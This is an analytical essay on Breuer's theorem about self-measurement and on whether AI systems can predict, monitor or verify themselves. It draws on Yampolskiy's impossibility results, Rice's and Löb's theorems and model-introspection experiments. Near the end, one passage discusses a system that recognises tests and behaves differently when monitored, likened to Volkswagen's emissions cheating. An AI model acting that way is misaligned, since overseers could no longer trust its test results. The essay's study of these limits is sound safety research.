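Breuer's paper came out in 1995, six years before Wolpert's *Computational capabilities of physical systems* appeared in *Physical Review E*, but there is little sign that Breuer influenced Wolpert. Wolpert's 2007 paper lists 50 references and his 2017 paper lists 47, and none are to Breuer. In the introduction to part I, Wolpert reviews earlier work on physical systems that act as Turing machines or have uncomputable futures, but doesn't mention self-measurement.

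The missing citations don't prove that Wolpert had never read Breuer, but a claim that Breuer influenced him would need other evidence. Breuer cites Popper, and both of Wolpert's later papers cite Popper's essay "The impossibility of self-prediction", along with a 1960 article on free choice by Donald MacKay. Wolpert considers Popper's and MacKay's arguments too informal. He also objects to MacKay's claim that a prediction about a person can't take account of the effect of telling that person about it, pointing out that engineers already have a theory of control systems that adapt to the effects of their own actions.

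## Does the theorem show that an AI cannot predict or verify itself?

Breuer's theorem limits what an AI system can find out about its complete present state, but it does not by itself show that the system cannot predict or verify itself. Those claims need other premises, and the researchers who make them in the AI literature rely on other results.

### Who cites Breuer?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the most prolific author of impossibility claims about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys more than forty such results. The preprint's 103 references include three of Wolpert's papers on inference devices but nothing by Breuer. The 2023 version in *ACM Computing Surveys* has 111 references and also cites Wolpert but not Breuer.

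Three of Yampolskiy's own papers don't cite Breuer either. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists 326 references, including three to the same papers by Wolpert but none to Breuer. Neither name appears among the 65 references of *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) or the 124 of *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Yampolskiy has over 200 publications, including the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), so he may cite Breuer elsewhere. Breuer's readers have mostly been physicists and philosophers of physics, such as Paul Benioff, who cited the paper in a 1998 article on quantum robots.

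The survey's omission of Breuer's theorem is a little surprising, because the theorem fits one of its categories. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five mechanisms. One is indistinguishability, where a map sends different things to the same result, so no amount of data lets anyone recover the original. The restriction map does this whenever proper inclusion holds. Breuer's theorem would be in the same category as unobservability in control theory, where an engineer can't infer a machine's internal state from its inputs and outputs.

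These papers do not use Breuer's theorem to argue that AI is limited, but someone else might, and the theorem certainly applies to AI systems. A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits of weights. An answer of a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 131,072, carries at most 17,000 bits. If the answer is the observer, a vast number of different models share each observer state.

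### The survey's theorem about self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy add their own theorem that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define an agent as aware of something if the agent observes it and has a model that predicts it. The model can be simpler than the thing it predicts.

The argument rests on six assumptions. An agent has limited computing resources, every process uses some of them, and there is a minimum that any process must use. Information takes time to travel. There is a limit to how long awareness of a process can lag behind the process itself. Finally, one can draw an "awareness graph", with an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of.

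The proof has two steps:

1. No process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on forever. A finite agent can't pay for this.
2. If the graph contains a process with no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, take a group of processes that the arrows connect to each other and to nothing else, and treat the group as one big process. By step 1 it can't be aware of itself, so the agent is unaware of it.

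Suppose an agent has a planner, a logger that monitors the planner, and a watchdog that monitors the logger, but nothing that monitors the watchdog. The theorem is convincing here, and it holds for any finite agent whose monitors form a hierarchy, because nothing monitors the one at the top.

If the logger also watches the watchdog, every process has a watcher, so the theorem depends on step 1, which is weak. A watchdog that counts its own runs and predicts that the next one will start in ten milliseconds observes and predicts itself with very little computation. The regress starts only if awareness of a process requires a separate model of each of its parts, and the definition doesn't require this.

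Step 2 also has a gap, because one of the three processes might be aware of all three even if the three together can't be aware of themselves. Breuer studied this kind of case, where a part measures the whole that contains it. But his theorem would rule out such awareness only if awareness meant distinguishing every state of the whole, which is far more than observing and predicting it. Brcic and Yampolskiy call their argument a proof sketch and leave open whether an awareness graph can contain loops.

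The two theorems give each other little support. The survey's theorem is about processes that run over time, and it depends on resources being finite. Breuer's concerns the state at one moment and holds however large the observer's resources are.

### Can an AI predict itself?

Breuer's limit also applies to exact forecasts of the whole system's next state, provided that two different states never lead to the same next state. By proper inclusion, there are two different states of the whole system with the same observer state. These lead to different next states, but the observer has the same reading in both cases and makes the same forecast, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

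If T merges states, the argument can fail. In the extreme case, T sends every state to the same one, as when a machine wipes its entire memory at midnight. Any observer inside the machine who knows this rule can predict the exact state just after midnight without measuring anything.

A less drastic example is the ten-bit machine with a four-bit register as its observer, where each step keeps the register and clears the other six bits. A register reading of 0110 is compatible with 64 current states, but all of them lead to 0110000000. The observer can always forecast the machine's exact next state if all the machine states that share an observer state lead to the same next state.

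Ordinary computers merge states constantly, because writing to a memory cell erases what was there. So for the bits of an AI system, the limit on the present doesn't automatically extend to the future. (If the laws of physics are reversible, the erased information survives in the computer's surroundings. An observer that had to forecast the computer *and* its surroundings would face the limit again.)

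Useful forecasts need far less than the exact state. A company that wants to know whether its AI assistant will refuse a request doesn't need every number in the assistant's memory. Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not predict which move their program would make, but could predict that it would try to win. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs. Some of these are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that one can still predict the large-scale behaviour of such systems by ignoring small details.

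Yampolskiy's impossibility proof is about people predicting a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. This argument doesn't work for self-prediction, because a system is exactly as smart as itself. The paper's closest statement about self-prediction is a quotation from Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who suggest that an AI could become too complex to predict its own behaviour. That may well be true of some systems, but it is a conjecture about complexity and is unrelated to Breuer's theorem.

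Two other obstacles are more relevant. The first is Wolpert's reversal, which applies even to a one-bit forecast. A program that does the opposite of whatever it forecasts will always be wrong about that action. The second is computation time. If a system has no shortcut for working out its answer, it can't forecast the answer before reaching it.

These obstacles matter most for a system that rewrites its own code. If the new version is smarter, the old one can't predict everything it will do. Yampolskiy quotes a principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that such a system has to verify and approve the new design without knowing its exact future actions.

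### Can an AI verify itself?

Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as staying within a desired set of states. Verifying this requires showing that no possible run of the system leaves the set. As with the unchanging bit in the two-bit world, the system's rules may be enough to prove this, but a perfect measurement of its present state may not be.

Breuer's theorem does matter when a system has to check its own condition while running. Suppose a safety module must confirm that nobody has tampered with the rest of the system. If tampering can leave the module's own state unchanged, the module can't detect it, because an observer inside a system can read a property only if that property depends on the observer's own state. An engineer can let the module inspect more of the system, but the module then relies on the inspection channel, where a fault could go unnoticed. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*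 (2016), another paper by Yampolskiy, makes the related point that an error in a self-verifier, a program that checks its own accuracy, could make it wrongly report that it is correct. For example, a program that only prints "verified" would pass its own test.

Rice's theorem is the important result for general claims that nobody can verify AI. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof shows that such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain password. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that silently runs P on x and then prints the password. Q prints the password exactly when P stops on x, so the checker could always tell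 whether P stops on x.

Unlike Breuer's theorem, this one applies equally to an outside auditor and to the system itself. But it rules out only a single method that works for *all* programs, so people may still be able to verify particular ones. Yampolskiy accepts this for a simple noughts-and-crosses program, which a person can check line by line and which he calls fully controllable and safe.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A language model with no outside tools and fixed limits on the length of its prompts and answers has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could test them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 prompts of a thousand tokens, which is too many to test in practice. Brcic and Yampolskiy class this kind of obstacle separately, as intractability.

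Löb's theorem specifically concerns self-trust. If a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. Such a system therefore can't establish in advance that all its proofs are reliable. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise this by saying that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, its own soundness.

An AI might be designed to change its code only after proving that the change is safe. It may be able to prove that a particular change is safe, or that its present code has some property. But by Löb's theorem, it can't prove from its own axioms alone that every change it proves safe will be safe. A stronger set of axioms can justify the first set, but the stronger set has the same problem. Löb's theorem applies to systems that reason by formal proof, so it doesn't apply to a language model that merely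 judges its own code to be safe, although that judgement may be much less reliable than a proof.

### How much is left without certainty?

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that complete safety guarantees are impossible because deduction has limits and because we don't know the axioms of the physical world. They add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". The journal version drops this sentence and is more guarded. *Impossibility Results in AI* recommends testing, auditing and guarantees that hold under stated conditions, and says that "Perfection is out of reach, but there is hope for practicality." Both versions say that impossibility results are much less strict once one allows for uncertainty.

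Testing can provide a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be about 5%. The tests are therefore good evidence that the rate is lower, as long as real use resembles the tests.

A system that can recognise a test might break that assumption. Yampolskiy quotes Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when monitored. This is a serious problem for testing, but Breuer's theorem doesn't help explain it, because the monitor is outside the system. The paper's own analogy from physics, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fits no better. Yampolskiy writes that one must stop a system from learning to assess its state, but with software, an engineer can often save a copy and examine it while the original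 keeps learning.

Yampolskiy would reply that even a small failure rate is too high, because for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". This judgement about acceptable risk may be right, but none of these theorems can establish it, and the same standard would make many other dangerous technologies unacceptable too.

### Experiments on model introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic directly tested whether language models can report on their own internal states. He found the pattern of internal activity that a model produces for a concept by comparing its activity on prompts about that concept with its activity on other prompts. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what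 the thought was about.

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own. This suggests that the model uses some record of its earlier internal state to answer, and that a false record can make that answer wrong.

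*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports a replication on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Llama also named the injected concept 20% of the time, but it did far worse when the researchers changed the task, for instance to a multiple-choice question. It was better at judging how strong an injection was. With four levels to choose from, it was right up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

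Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this. Their result doesn't contradict Lindsey's, because they studied different models and a different kind of self-knowledge, but it shows why a correct self-report isn't enough to establish special access, since the report may be correct simply because it is true of similar models too.

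None of these results tests Breuer's theorem. Success means that the model's answer depends on some feature of its internal activity, and the theorem allows this for any number of features. Even a model that named the injected concept every time would be choosing from a short list, while a single layer of a large model contains thousands of numbers for each token. Failure doesn't confirm the theorem either, because the theorem implies only that some states must look the same to the observer, not that an injected thought about bread must look the same as no injection. A model's training and design determine whether it can learn to tell those two apart.
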